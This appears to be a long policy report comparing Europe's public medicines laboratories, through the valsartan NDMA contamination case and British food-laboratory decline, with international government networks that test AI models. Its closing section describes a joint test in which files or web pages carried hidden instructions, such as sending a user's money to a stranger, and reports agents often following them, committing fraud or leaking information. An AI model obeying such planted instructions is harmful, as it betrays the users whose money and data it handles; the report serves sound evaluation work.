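In November 2011 Huahai approved a new way of making valsartan to raise yield and cut costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011, says FDA warning letter*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the company had not evaluated how the change might affect quality, BioPharma Dive reports. All manufacturers together sold 10 billion valsartan pills worldwide in 2017, according to Harney and Hirschler (2018) in Reuters' *Toxin at heart of drug recall shows holes in medical safety net*.

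FDA inspectors sent Huahai lists of quality defects in November 2016 and May 2017, before anyone found NDMA (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*).

On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. The FDA wrote in its warning letter to the company that the peak was NDMA. In every account a company rather than a public laboratory identified the toxin, but the accounts differ on which company. Huahai said it had found the NDMA while optimising its process. Novartis told Reuters that its generics arm, Sandoz, had spotted it in intensive tests before buying more valsartan, whereas Fortune (2022) describes the tests as routine.

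The authorities then acted quickly. These dates come from *Incident Management* (O'Donnell, 2019), a talk at a meeting EMA held to review the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2018 | EMA learns that Huahai has warned its customers |
| 26 June | EMA informs the national authorities through the rapid alert network for medicines |
| 28 June | The case goes to a network that handles major incidents |
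| 5 July | A formal EU review of valsartan medicines begins |
| August | A second contaminant, N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), turns up in valsartan and losartan |
| September | European inspections of sartan factories begin |
| December | Authorities ask all companies selling sartans to test each batch of active ingredient before using it |

*EU Recalls Some Valsartan Medicines Over Impurity* (Mulero, 2018) reported on 6 July that recalls had begun. The EU and the United States banned valsartan from Huahai's plant on 28 September, according to Pink Sheet's *The Reaction To Valsartan Impurities* (2019).

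After German authorities found NDEA in losartan from an Indian manufacturer, Hetero Labs, EMA also extended the review to losartan and three other sartans with a similar structure: candesartan, irbesartan and olmesartan (EMA's *Valsartan*).

### How the contaminant formed

The five sartans all contain a tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Manufacturers usually build it with an azide, a highly reactive nitrogen compound, and then have to destroy whatever azide is left. Huahai used sodium nitrite for this, which turns into nitrous acid under acidic conditions. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, and the two products react:

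dimethylamine + nitrous acid → NDMA + water

*The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* (Ruepp, Frötschl et al., 2021) explains that in several sartans the tetrazole ring was formed in the last step of making the active ingredient, which led to high levels of NDMA. In candesartan the ring often forms earlier, so later purification can remove the NDMA.

NDEA forms in the same way from a different starting material. EDQM's *Update on detection of nitrosamines in valsartan and validated testing method* reports that NDEA was found in valsartan Huahai had made by its older process. Undoing the 2011 change would therefore not have solved the problem.

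Some contamination came from outside the reaction. Bruguera (2019), in a presentation for the EDQM, lists shared production lines and solvents recycled by other companies among the causes. An assessor could easily miss these, because the description of a manufacturing process does not normally include solvent recovery.

### Why the usual tests missed it

Chemists measure such small amounts in parts per million (ppm). Wierer (2019), in *Supply Chain Management and Surveillance*, contrasts ordinary impurities, at 500 to 1,000 ppm, with a nitrosamine at 0.03 ppm. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) gives an average of 60 ppm of NDMA across 6,833 batches of Huahai's valsartan active ingredient, and 240 ppm in the worst batch. But in a pharmacopoeia test for impurities, such as the one in the monograph on fludrocortisone acetate, a chemist may disregard anything below 0.05%. That is 500 ppm, more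 than twice the level in Huahai's worst batch.

Testing more samples with the same methods would not have helped. Huahai's batches contained an average of 60 ppm of NDMA, so a laboratory with a suitable test would probably have found it in the first batch it examined.

Medicines laboratories could run such a test with standard equipment. The French OMCL later measured NDMA in valsartan with liquid chromatography and an ultraviolet detector. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA also told Huahai that the company's own solvent tests might have contained signs of NDMA. European inspectors criticised the company for not properly investigating unknown peaks.

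The main obstacle was that nobody had thought of nitrosamines. In EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, European regulators acknowledged that they had not previously recognised the compounds as possible impurities in sartans. The chemistry was not new, since EMA's assessment cites a 1967 paper on a closely related reaction.

Public assessors could also have spotted the risk in the manufacturer's documents. The EDQM had issued a certificate of suitability for Huahai's valsartan. Such a certificate confirms that a pharmacopoeia monograph can control the purity of an ingredient made by a particular process. After the discovery, the EDQM reread the manufacturing information in all its files on valsartan and related ingredients, and contacted the companies whose products might be at risk (EDQM (2018)). At least some of the files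 therefore already contained enough information to identify the risk.

### Eleven weeks to a published method

OMCLs joined the investigation in early July. About eleven weeks later, on 21 September, the EDQM published the laboratories' first three methods for measuring NDMA in sartans (EDQM, *OMCLs release three methods for determination of NDMA in sartans*, 2018).

The Irish OMCL in Galway heated the sample in a closed vial and analysed the vapour with gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The German OMCL in Karlsruhe combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, and the French OMCL in Montpellier used the ultraviolet method. Laboratories in Bavaria and Switzerland later added their own methods.

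Having three methods for one contaminant let other laboratories choose one that suited their instruments. Laboratories could also check one method's results against another's, since two methods that work differently are unlikely to share the same error. The European pharmaceutical industry federation, EFPIA, singled out the fact that different regulators had developed different methods as a strength of the response (EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020)).

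The EDQM coordinated a group of 13 OMCLs, roughly a fifth of the network, and obtained the contaminated material the laboratories needed to validate their methods. It also gave them a common format for reporting plans and results, and drew up a sampling plan with EMA, national authorities and inspectors. The sampling plan covered recalled products, valsartan still on the market, other sartans and samples inspectors took at factories.

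Publishing the methods allowed companies to use them too. Companies could not pay OMCLs to test their products because, according to EDQM's *Nitrosamine testing activities of the OMCL Network*, OMCLs work only for public authorities. EMA asked companies to use one of the three OMCL methods if possible, so that it could compare their results.

The work still strained the network. Wierer lists shortages of analytical capacity, suitable instruments, validated methods and reference standards. Samples could be hard to obtain, particularly from outside the EU, and it was often unclear which supplier's valsartan had gone into a given batch of tablets.

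### What 13 laboratories found

By November 2019 the laboratories had tested 2,249 samples for NDMA and 1,644 for NDEA. For comparison, the whole network tested almost 1,300 marketed medicines in its regular programmes in 2018. The table combines Wierer's figures for active ingredients and finished medicines.

| Medicine | Tested for NDMA | Above the limit | Tested for NDEA | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
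| Valsartan | 753 | 323 | 446 | 89 |
| Losartan | 328 | 0 | 337 | 3 |
| Irbesartan | 280 | 0 | 335 | 55 |
| Olmesartan | 326 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Candesartan | 444 | 0 | 289 | 0 |
| Telmisartan | 118 | 0 | – | – |

The laboratories deliberately tested recalled products, so the 43% failure rate for NDMA in valsartan is not an estimate for the whole market. One manufacturer, presumably Huahai, accounted for 295 of the 323 failures.

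None of the 1,378 samples of losartan, irbesartan, olmesartan and candesartan exceeded the NDMA limit for its drug, so doctors had alternatives to valsartan. But the limits were much higher for candesartan and olmesartan, because patients take smaller doses of them.

According to Wierer, the results triggered or supported recalls and the suspension of certificates. By the end of January 2019 the EDQM had suspended 11 certificates: seven for valsartan, two for irbesartan and two for losartan.

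Even in an emergency, the public laboratories tested far less than the manufacturers. Huahai reported NDMA results for 6,833 batches of its valsartan, while the OMCLs tested 249 samples of active ingredients from all manufacturers. In *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, Spinei (2019) told the same meeting that testing by authorities cannot replace testing by manufacturers.

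However, many companies were slow to produce data. Thirty-four companies selling valsartan medicines replied to EMA, but only 11 supplied NDMA results for their finished products. The OMCLs' results, though few, were therefore valuable, especially in the first months.

### Turning a daily intake into a limit

Regulators first had to decide how much NDMA a patient could take each day. They started from the dose that gives half of a group of rats tumours over a lifetime, 0.096 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Under international guidance, the acceptable extra risk from an impurity is one cancer in 100,000 people treated for life. That is 50,000 times lower than one in two, so EMA divided the dose by 50,000 and multiplied it by a body weight of 50 kg:

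0.096 mg/kg ÷ 50,000 × 50 kg = 96 nanograms (ng) a day

One ppm is one nanogram per milligram. The limit for valsartan, with a maximum daily dose of 320 mg, is therefore:

96 ng ÷ 320 mg = 0.3 ppm

The average Huahai batch contained about 200 times as much. EMA used the same calculation to set interim limits for the other sartans, with a maximum daily intake of 26.5 ng for NDEA, which is more potent.

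| Active ingredient | Maximum daily dose | NDMA limit | NDEA limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valsartan | 320 mg | 0.300 ppm | 0.082 ppm |
| Irbesartan | 300 mg | 0.320 ppm | 0.088 ppm |
| Losartan | 150 mg | 0.640 ppm | 0.177 ppm |
| Olmesartan | 40 mg | 2.400 ppm | 0.663 ppm |
| Candesartan | 32 mg | 3.000 ppm | 0.820 ppm |

*Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan* notes that Japan set a limit of 0.599 ppm for valsartan. A daily intake of 96 ng with a maximum dose of 160 mg would give almost exactly that figure, so the regulators may have agreed about the danger.

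EMA planned to replace the interim limits after two years with a single limit of 0.03 ppm, which the OMCLs' data suggested laboratories could measure. EMA's assessment explains that companies needed time to change their processes without causing shortages, although Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, objected that EMA had not justified the delay. In November 2020, before the stricter limit was due, EMA decided to base the limits on the one-in-100,000 risk and apply them to finished medicines instead of active ingredients (EMA's *Nitrosamines*).

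### The risk to patients and the disruption

EMA estimated the risk for someone who took the highest dose of the most contaminated tablets, with an average of 24.1 micrograms (µg) of NDMA a day, for six years. It assumed that the risk depends only on the total amount taken:

amount taken = 24.1 µg × 2,190 days = 52,779 µg

amount for a risk of 1 in 100,000 = 0.096 µg × 25,550 days = 2,453 µg

extra risk = 52,779 ÷ 2,453 = 21.5 in 100,000

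Adding four years of exposure to NDEA raised the estimate to 29.5 in 100,000, or about one in 3,400. The FDA estimated one extra cancer in 8,000 patients who took the highest dose for four years, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Per year of treatment, the FDA's estimate is close to EMA's figure for NDMA alone.

These figures are calculated from animal experiments, not counts of patients with cancer. EMA considers them likely to overstate the risk, and another accepted method gave 10 to 14 in 100,000 for NDMA. Most patients would also have taken a lower dose, used a less contaminated product or taken the medicine for less time. For comparison, about one person in two develops cancer in their lifetime.

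The recalls affected about 40% of valsartan patients in Germany, according to *Hypertension trials update*. Authorities told patients to see a doctor or pharmacist and not to stop treatment on their own, because stopping was more dangerous than the contamination. The European Heart Network later complained that patients had to go back and forth between doctors and pharmacists to get information and the right medicine. It wanted health professionals to hear such news before the media did.

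### Whether the network succeeded

At the OMCL network's annual meeting in May 2019, Ian Hudson, the head of Britain's medicines regulator, called the valsartan case an example of successful work sharing (EDQM's *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year's activity at annual meeting* (2019)). O'Donnell judged the authorities' actions "effective and proportionate" but also listed shortcomings. Both were assessing a system in which regulators had taken part.

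The public laboratories deserve praise for their response, but they did not find NDMA in valsartan during the six years patients were taking the contaminated tablets. The first recalls began eleven weeks before the OMCLs published a test method, so the authorities had to rely on what Huahai had told its customers. If the company had kept quiet, contaminated tablets could have stayed on sale much longer.

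Once the laboratories knew what to look for, they detected new problems, as the German finding in losartan shows. They also helped establish which manufacturers and medicines were affected. The paper review probably mattered at least as much. O'Donnell called the EDQM's work on the manufacturing processes "pivotal" to decisions about recalls.

It is harder to say how much of this work required a network, since the FDA, Health Canada and Taiwan's regulator also developed methods. Pooling more clearly helped the laboratories test many samples from many national markets, which one European laboratory could hardly have done alone.

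An AI testing network could likewise check other developers' models within weeks of a first report of a dangerous behaviour, but it would still need that first report.

Outsiders can also be the first to report contamination. In June 2019 the online pharmacy Valisure told the FDA it had found dimethylformamide, the solvent involved in forming NDMA, in valsartan from several companies (Insurance Journal, 2019).

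### What regulators changed

European regulators began reviewing the case in May 2019 and published their recommendations in June 2020. They had needed time to work out which products to recall because no central database linked the makers of active ingredients to finished medicines. Manufacturers also did not understand their own processes well enough. According to Pink Sheet's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson*, the main recommendation was that manufacturers should collect information on how they had developed a process and show it to inspectors.

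EFPIA supported having laboratories in the network that could handle such cases, but argued that existing guidance would have prevented the contamination if the manufacturer had applied it. It also asked regulators to examine the apparent delay in finding the problem. AESGP, a trade body for non-prescription medicines, said that companies can find it hard to check their suppliers because some limit access to documents or parts of the factory, and an auditor may have to pay £5,000 just to enter. By April 2025 regulators had addressed most of the recommendations, according to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025).

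In an emergency, publishing methods on a public website was clearly better than revising the pharmacopoeia, which lagged behind the laboratories. Revised monographs with the interim limits took effect on 1 January 2020, 18 months after the first recalls, and the European Pharmacopoeia Commission later reworded them and removed their nitrosamine test to match EMA's new policy (EDQM's *N-nitrosamine contamination in brief*).

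The largest change was to companies' duties. In September 2019 regulators told companies to assess the risk of nitrosamines in every medicine with a chemically made active ingredient, and they later added biological medicines. A company that finds a risk must test the product and, if the test confirms a nitrosamine, reduce or control it. Regulators extended the final deadline for chemical medicines to October 2023 because sensitive test methods were hard to develop. The duty lasts as long as a medicine is on sale, and authorities can check compliance through inspections and market sampling (HMA's *Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders*).

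### Ranitidine, metformin and later cases

Ranitidine, a heartburn medicine, presented a different problem. Regulators began reviewing it in September 2019 after reports of too much NDMA. They concluded that the drug itself seemed to break down into NDMA over time, so cleaning up the factory would not have been enough. The EU suspended all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

In metformin, a diabetes medicine, the contamination seemed to arise when companies made the tablets. Zmysłowski, Książek and Szterk (2020), in *N-Nitrosodimethylamine Contamination in the Metformin Finished Products*, tested 105 samples from 13 manufacturers at Poland's National Medicines Institute. The NDMA limit was 0.032 ppm, or 96 ng in a daily dose of 3,000 mg, and was low because patients take so much metformin. They found no NDMA in the active ingredient they obtained, but 35 of the finished products exceeded the limit,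 so a laboratory that tested only the active ingredient would have missed the problem.

By then the OMCLs had the instruments and experience to respond faster. In February 2020 the Swiss OMCL issued instructions for using its sartan method on metformin, and two German laboratories developed methods for both metformin and ranitidine.

Most newly reported nitrosamines form from the active ingredient, and about 40% of marketed medicines may be at risk. Each of these nitrosamines needs its own test, so the work has become harder to share. The Bavarian OMCL has developed a test for the nitrosamine found in sitagliptin, the diabetes medicine in the earlier worked example. A tablet with 97.2% of the labelled amount of sitagliptin would pass the test for content whether or not it contained the nitrosamine.

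## Paying for public laboratories and keeping their staff

Medicines laboratories could join the valsartan investigation in July 2018 because they already employed chemists who knew how to look for traces of an impurity. Governments also have to pay these chemists in years without such an investigation, when finance ministries have the least reason to value their work.

European public laboratories get their money in four main ways, and many combine several.

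| Source of money | Independence | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| National budget | The laboratory does not need the companies it tests, but depends on the government | Can cover rarely used skills until the next round of cuts |
| Fees from manufacturers | The laboratory may fear losing a customer | Income follows the number of batches, so little is left for other work |
| EU and Council of Europe funds | No company or single government controls the money | Pays for shared methods, audits and comparison tests, but not for most laboratories' own staff |
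| Contracts with private laboratories | The laboratory may also work for the food industry | The company tends to keep only the tests that pay |

Fee income can fall suddenly. The number of COVID-19 vaccine batches released by official medicines control laboratories fell by about four fifths between 2022 and 2023, so a laboratory that charged per batch could have lost that share of its COVID-19 vaccine fees in a year. Companies can also challenge fees in court. In June 2026 the High Court found that Britain's Food Standards Agency had been charging slaughterhouses unlawfully for inspections (West, 2026, *High Court finds FSA was unlawfully charging slaughterhouses for inspections*). A laboratory that depended on compulsory fees would run a similar risk.

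The EU co-funds the work programme of the OMCL network. According to the EDQM, members had to reorganise and redeploy resources in 2023 to overcome logistical, economic and political difficulties. Its annual report gives figures for the network's audits and tests but not for its members' staff or budgets, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OMCLs are shrinking. Much more information is available about Britain's food laboratories, which get most of their income from payments per sample.

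### The decline of Britain's public analysts

A public analyst is a chemist who examines food for local councils, for example to find an undeclared allergen or meat from a cheaper species. Other laboratories do most of the tests for bacteria. Only a public analyst can sign the certificate that a council uses as evidence against a food business. The job requires a qualification called the Mastership in Chemical Analysis, and until recently the pass rate for one of its exams was only 20%.

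The Food Standards Agency appoints the official laboratories in England and Wales but does not pay them to stay ready. Its *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022) explains that the laboratories get most of their money from testing samples sent in by councils.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official samples, UK | 92,122 (2010/11) | 68,471 (2014/15) | 26% |
| Samples not for microbiology, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 28,865 (2013/14) | 10,398 (2019) | 64% |
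| Public analyst laboratories, England and Wales | 9 (2013) | 5 (2022) | 44% |
| Public analysts | 39 (2008) | fewer than 20 (2026) | over half |

The UK sample totals come from the Association of Public Analysts, as reported in FoodNavigator's *Public Analyst function to end at West Yorkshire lab* (2018). The narrower count comes from the Food Standards Agency's *Update on GB Official Laboratories Capability Building* (2023), which adds that sampling has since levelled off, apart from a dip during the pandemic.

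Councils took fewer samples because they lacked money and staff. One went from about 400 a year to 120, according to Food Safety News' *FSA research confirms sampling decline* (2021). The Food Standards Agency worsened the shortage of money in 2016–17 by ending its national sampling programme, which had cost £2.2 million in its peak year. The agency considered the programme complex and poor value, but many councils could not replace the money.

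Staffordshire's laboratory closed in February 2018, West Yorkshire's stopped its public analyst work a month later, and Worcestershire's closed at the end of that year, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025). By 2022, two of the five remaining laboratories in England and Wales were private, and one private supplier did most of the testing. Scotland has four laboratories and Northern Ireland has none.

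The profession had been shrinking for much longer. In Food Manufacture's *Shortages of public analysts threaten industry's ability to detect food fraud* (2008), the association's president said that the number of analysts had halved in just over ten years and that the situation was "getting to crisis point". The number has since halved again. Duncan Campbell recounts in *Chemistry World* that the association had over 100 members at its peak and fewer than 20 by 2023, when it decided to wind itself up.

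The president also predicted that food fraud would "rocket". This is hard to check, because councils that take fewer samples also find less fraud.

### How a laboratory loses a skill

Most of the cost of a test does not depend on how often the laboratory runs it. Suppose a laboratory spends £20,000 a year on accreditation, maintenance and training for one method, plus £50 for each sample. It charges £150, about what councils pay to have the species of meat identified. (The costs are made up.) If the number of samples falls from 400 to 120, as it did at the council above, the laboratory's yearly result changes as follows:

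400 × (£150 − £50) − £20,000 = £20,000 surplus

120 × (£150 − £50) − £20,000 = £8,000 loss

To break even on 120 samples, the laboratory would have to charge about £217 each. A council with a fixed budget would then send even fewer, so the laboratory may well drop the method.

In a 2022 survey, councils mostly reported testing for allergens and for species of meat and fish, which were among the cheapest tests. The five laboratories in England and Wales reported little or no British capability in pesticides, food supplements and materials that touch food. No official laboratory in Great Britain could test for genetically modified organisms. One laboratory that closed had been accredited to screen Chinese rice for them, according to Food Safety News' *Figures show decline in sampling and food standards controls* (2019).

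When laboratories lose samples, they also lose the next generation of staff. Minton Treharne and Davies, a private laboratory, told the Food Standards Agency that thirty years ago a laboratory might have had five or more people who had qualified or nearly qualified as public analysts. Now it has one or two, in its most senior posts. The company said vacancies used to come up every quarter and now come up once a year at most. Potential trainees told it that they were put off by the shortage of jobs, the decline of the service and the excessive workload of qualified analysts, but not by the exams.

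The company would gain from more sampling, so it is not neutral, but the agency's figures support its claim. From June 2018 to June 2023, the average number of newly qualified analysts appointed in England was zero a year.

The company said a laboratory in this position can still meet ordinary demand, but it thought the service would struggle in an emergency. Other options are limited. Britain's national reference laboratories have unused capacity, but their tests are often too expensive for routine control. Laboratories in the EU can help, although some samples have got stuck at EU ports since Brexit.

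### The Elliott Review and what followed

After the horsemeat fraud of 2013, the British government asked Professor Chris Elliott to review the country's food supply networks. His final report came out on 4 September 2014 (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2014). One of its main conclusions was that England needed a strategy to keep a resilient network of laboratories that could test whether food is authentic.

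Ministers accepted this in Defra's *Government response to the Elliott review* (2014) and promised more uniform methods and a virtual network of "centres of excellence". But they saw no short-term problem, because the laboratories had "coped well" with the horsemeat tests.

That was weak evidence about future emergencies, because identifying meat species is one of the tests that councils still buy and laboratories have therefore kept. A rarer contaminant would have tested the laboratories more severely. England and Wales also had nine public analyst laboratories in 2013, and only five of those remained by 2022. That year the Food Standards Agency acknowledged that earlier reviews had called for immediate improvements and had warned that some tests might disappear from the market.

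The agency then obtained £2.1 million a year for 2022 to 2025, which roughly doubled its budget for this work. It gave laboratories grants for equipment and accreditation, supported trainees and paid reference laboratories to develop methods that EU laboratories had previously supplied. It had also been buying its own survey samples since 2020, for an average of £558,000 a year, partly to keep the laboratories in practice. No public analyst laboratory closed between 2019 and September 2023. The agency credits its own support, and the timing makes that plausible, but sampling had also stopped falling, which may have helped the laboratories stay open.

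The effort to rescue public laboratories is still small. *Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026) reports that the agency spent £317,000 on laboratory grants and £72,000 on training in 2025/26. Eight trainees sat exams in 2025. If four of them qualify, the profession will grow by more than a fifth, not counting retirements. The agency plans to review in 2026/27 whether the current laboratory model can last. *FSA voices concern about lack of local authority resources for food safety* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that the agency is also concerned that councils' food teams lack sustainable funding for the checks the law requires.

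### Whether fewer samples and private laboratories are enough

In 2022 the Food Standards Agency made the best case against simply restoring the old sample numbers. It argued that nobody can say what the right number is, that well-chosen samples reveal more faults, and that public laboratories should not repeat what companies already do. One industry group, the Food Industry Intelligence Network, runs over 50,000 authenticity tests a year, nearly five times the number of official non-microbiological samples in 2019.

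Targeted sampling finds faults. In 2026 the agency reported that 36% of its samples from smaller retailers broke the rules (West, 2026, *More than a third of food samples from small retailers non-compliant*). Its retail survey also led it to act on risks in Dubai-style chocolate and to alert the industry to the substitution of goat meat. As with risk-based testing of medicines, the samples were targeted, so the 36% does not describe food in general.

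Targeting samples makes the laboratories' financial problem worse. Minton Treharne and Davies pointed out that laboratories receive few targeted samples for each kind of test, so each sample takes more effort. Even if a council chooses its samples well, the laboratory may therefore be unable to afford the test method. Relying on the industry's tests does not solve this, because a public laboratory needs its own testing practice to check a company's claims.

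Private laboratories already do most of the official testing in England and Wales, and in 2022 the agency judged capability sufficient for current demand in most areas. Their record on common tests therefore gives no strong reason to exclude them. Rare tests are the difficulty, as the agency showed by comparing food testing with forensic science.

In 2010 the British government announced that it would close the state-owned Forensic Science Service, which it said was losing £2 million a month. The service shut in 2012. It had provided 60% of forensic services, and the government expected companies to take over. One large company went into administration, and another suspended its toxicology work after allegations that someone had manipulated data. Trials were delayed, and niche tests became expensive or impossible to obtain. A fall in police spending on forensics, from about £120 million in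 2008 to £50 million in 2019, also contributed to these problems. WiredGov reports that a parliamentary committee has since urged ministers to assess the risks of a near-monopoly among the remaining providers and to ensure that police contracts pay a fair price.

A company can keep a rare test available if somebody pays it to do so. The authority would have to buy readiness under a separate contract, with proof that the laboratory can still perform the test. Payment per sample will not achieve this, whoever owns the laboratory. (The same applies to an AI evaluation that a government needs only occasionally.)

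### Laboratories with steadier funding

In UK food microbiology, by comparison, public health bodies do most of the testing, and the numbers of laboratories and samples have stayed fairly stable. According to Pierce, the microbiology reference laboratory was central to the British response when a toxin contaminated infant formula in 2025 and 2026. But the number of food examiners, the microbiology equivalent of public analysts, fell from 55 to 39 between 2013 and 2023, according to Food Safety News' *UK lab audit shows testing capacity gaps* (2025). Public ownership seems to have kept the laboratories open, but they still lost specialists.

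Ireland's public analysts work for the national health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and their laboratories divide the national reference roles among themselves. The HSE's *EU National Reference Laboratory* lists the Cork laboratory as the reference laboratory for metals and another laboratory for mycotoxins. In 2024 those two and the Galway laboratory jointly took on the role for food improvement agents, such as additives. A reference role gives a laboratory a legal duty that a budget official cannot quietly drop, though the government still decides how much to spend on it.

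The Netherlands went further and moved its food testing into one central system. This took 14 years and a lot of money, so the Food Standards Agency ruled it out as a quick remedy for England and Wales.

### Whether sharing work invites cuts

When Staffordshire's laboratory closed, the council wrote to a public analyst at another laboratory to appoint them, without asking first. The analyst declined because their own laboratory was about to close too. Each council could save money by closing its laboratory as long as others stayed open, and nobody was responsible for keeping them open.

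This is not quite evidence against sharing, because the English laboratories were competing for council contracts, whereas OMCLs agree to split work and exchange results. The Danish OMCL did share its work on radioactive medicines and still lost it, but the government was making cuts across the whole state, and nothing suggests that it chose this work because neighbours could take over. Sharing probably does make a cut easier to defend, since a minister can say that the country will still have access to the test.

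That may be a good bargain for a very small country. It can name a reference laboratory abroad and keep access to specialist skills without employing the specialist. The arrangement is riskier for the host country, which pays the fixed costs while its neighbours pay only for the samples they send, or pay nothing.

A network could remove much of the temptation by splitting those fixed costs. In the example above, five countries would each pay £4,000 a year to keep the method available, whether or not they sent any samples. In return, the host would have to give notice before closing. Eighteen months' notice would be reasonable, since transferring the methods for a new vaccine can take that long. The other OMCLs had far less time to replace the Danish work on radioactive medicines.

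## How governments test AI models now and what they already share

Nine countries and the European Union already share some of their work on testing AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

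The United States also has political aims for the network. NIST, the American standards agency, houses the US testing center. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the center takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The scientists who started the OMCL network had the narrower aim of being able to rely on each other's results.

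### Common advice, but no duty to accept a result

The members published their first points of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, estimate the uncertainty of their results and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The members had not agreed which details evaluators should keep secret, or how closely reports should follow a fixed template.

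More detailed guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It assumes the evaluator is using a test someone else wrote. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) and studies of how much a model helps people do something. It would not cover the British institute's simulated attack on a company network or its attempt to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

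Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria. But if they want to know the most that each model can do, they may prompt the models differently, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. This is sensible, but it gives evaluators much more freedom than a pharmacopoeia method gives a chemist, so two institutes can both follow the guidance and still get different scores for the same model.

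The document also leaves open whether running an evaluation with less computing power counts as good practice, a question that matters a great deal to the network's smaller members.

No member appears to be required to accept another's result. Members have agreed that others should be able to repeat a test, whereas the EU's rule on vaccine batches is meant to make repeat testing unnecessary. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could agree on a model's score but disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

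Individual members have also published advice on some of the open questions. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute says evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should still withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for getting past safeguards. Public laboratories already take this approach with falsified medicines, because falsifiers can learn from a published test what to evade.

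### The first two joint exercises

The network has run three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024 and the second in February 2025. The second examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages.

Small members could take part without running a model. Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside organisations whose researchers helped Australia, including a university institute and a security laboratory.

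*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises this arrangement as "extractive collaboration". Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own software with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had a right to repeat the evaluation. The paper describes the methods as rigorous but says Kenya could not have used them to check Singapore's work.

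A small medicines laboratory that sends samples abroad also depends on someone else's analysis, but it has its own equipment for other tests and can usually obtain more of the medicine.

### The third exercise, on AI agents

The third exercise was the largest so far. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives its publication date as July 2025, and the full report is *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026). Every member except the United States took part, although the cybersecurity tests used software from the US center.

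UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a joint test of AI agents and what each participant did. The participants split the exercise into two strands. One examined whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the other examined how well they could solve hacking puzzles.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Leading the fraud and leakage strand and running its main tests | Singapore |
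| Contributing new tasks and tools | France, Kenya |
| Checking Singapore's labels for the English answers | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Testing other models and settings for fraud and leakage | France, South Korea |
| Leading the cybersecurity strand | United Kingdom |
| Running the cybersecurity tests | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Analysing records of the agents' work on the puzzles | Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea, EU AI Office |

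Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests on two models, which the report calls Model A and Model B. Each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague or risky, so the agent had to notice the danger itself. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

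Model A behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and Model B in 23%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, where some reached about 99%, but that exercise used different models and its tasks were conversations.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. If the 156 tasks were a random sample from a much larger set, the margin of error for the difference would be:

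1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 ÷ 156) = about 11 percentage points

The gap of about 10 points could therefore be chance. A task-by-task comparison might be somewhat more precise, because the tasks were the same in both languages. Model A's English pass rate also differs between chapters, at 57.1% in the Canadian chapter on Farsi and 60% in the French chapter. The difference may come from how each chapter treated unclassifiable answers, which a common method would have to specify.

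A model can also pass a test without being cautious. Model B leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. Canada's researchers think this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models become more capable.

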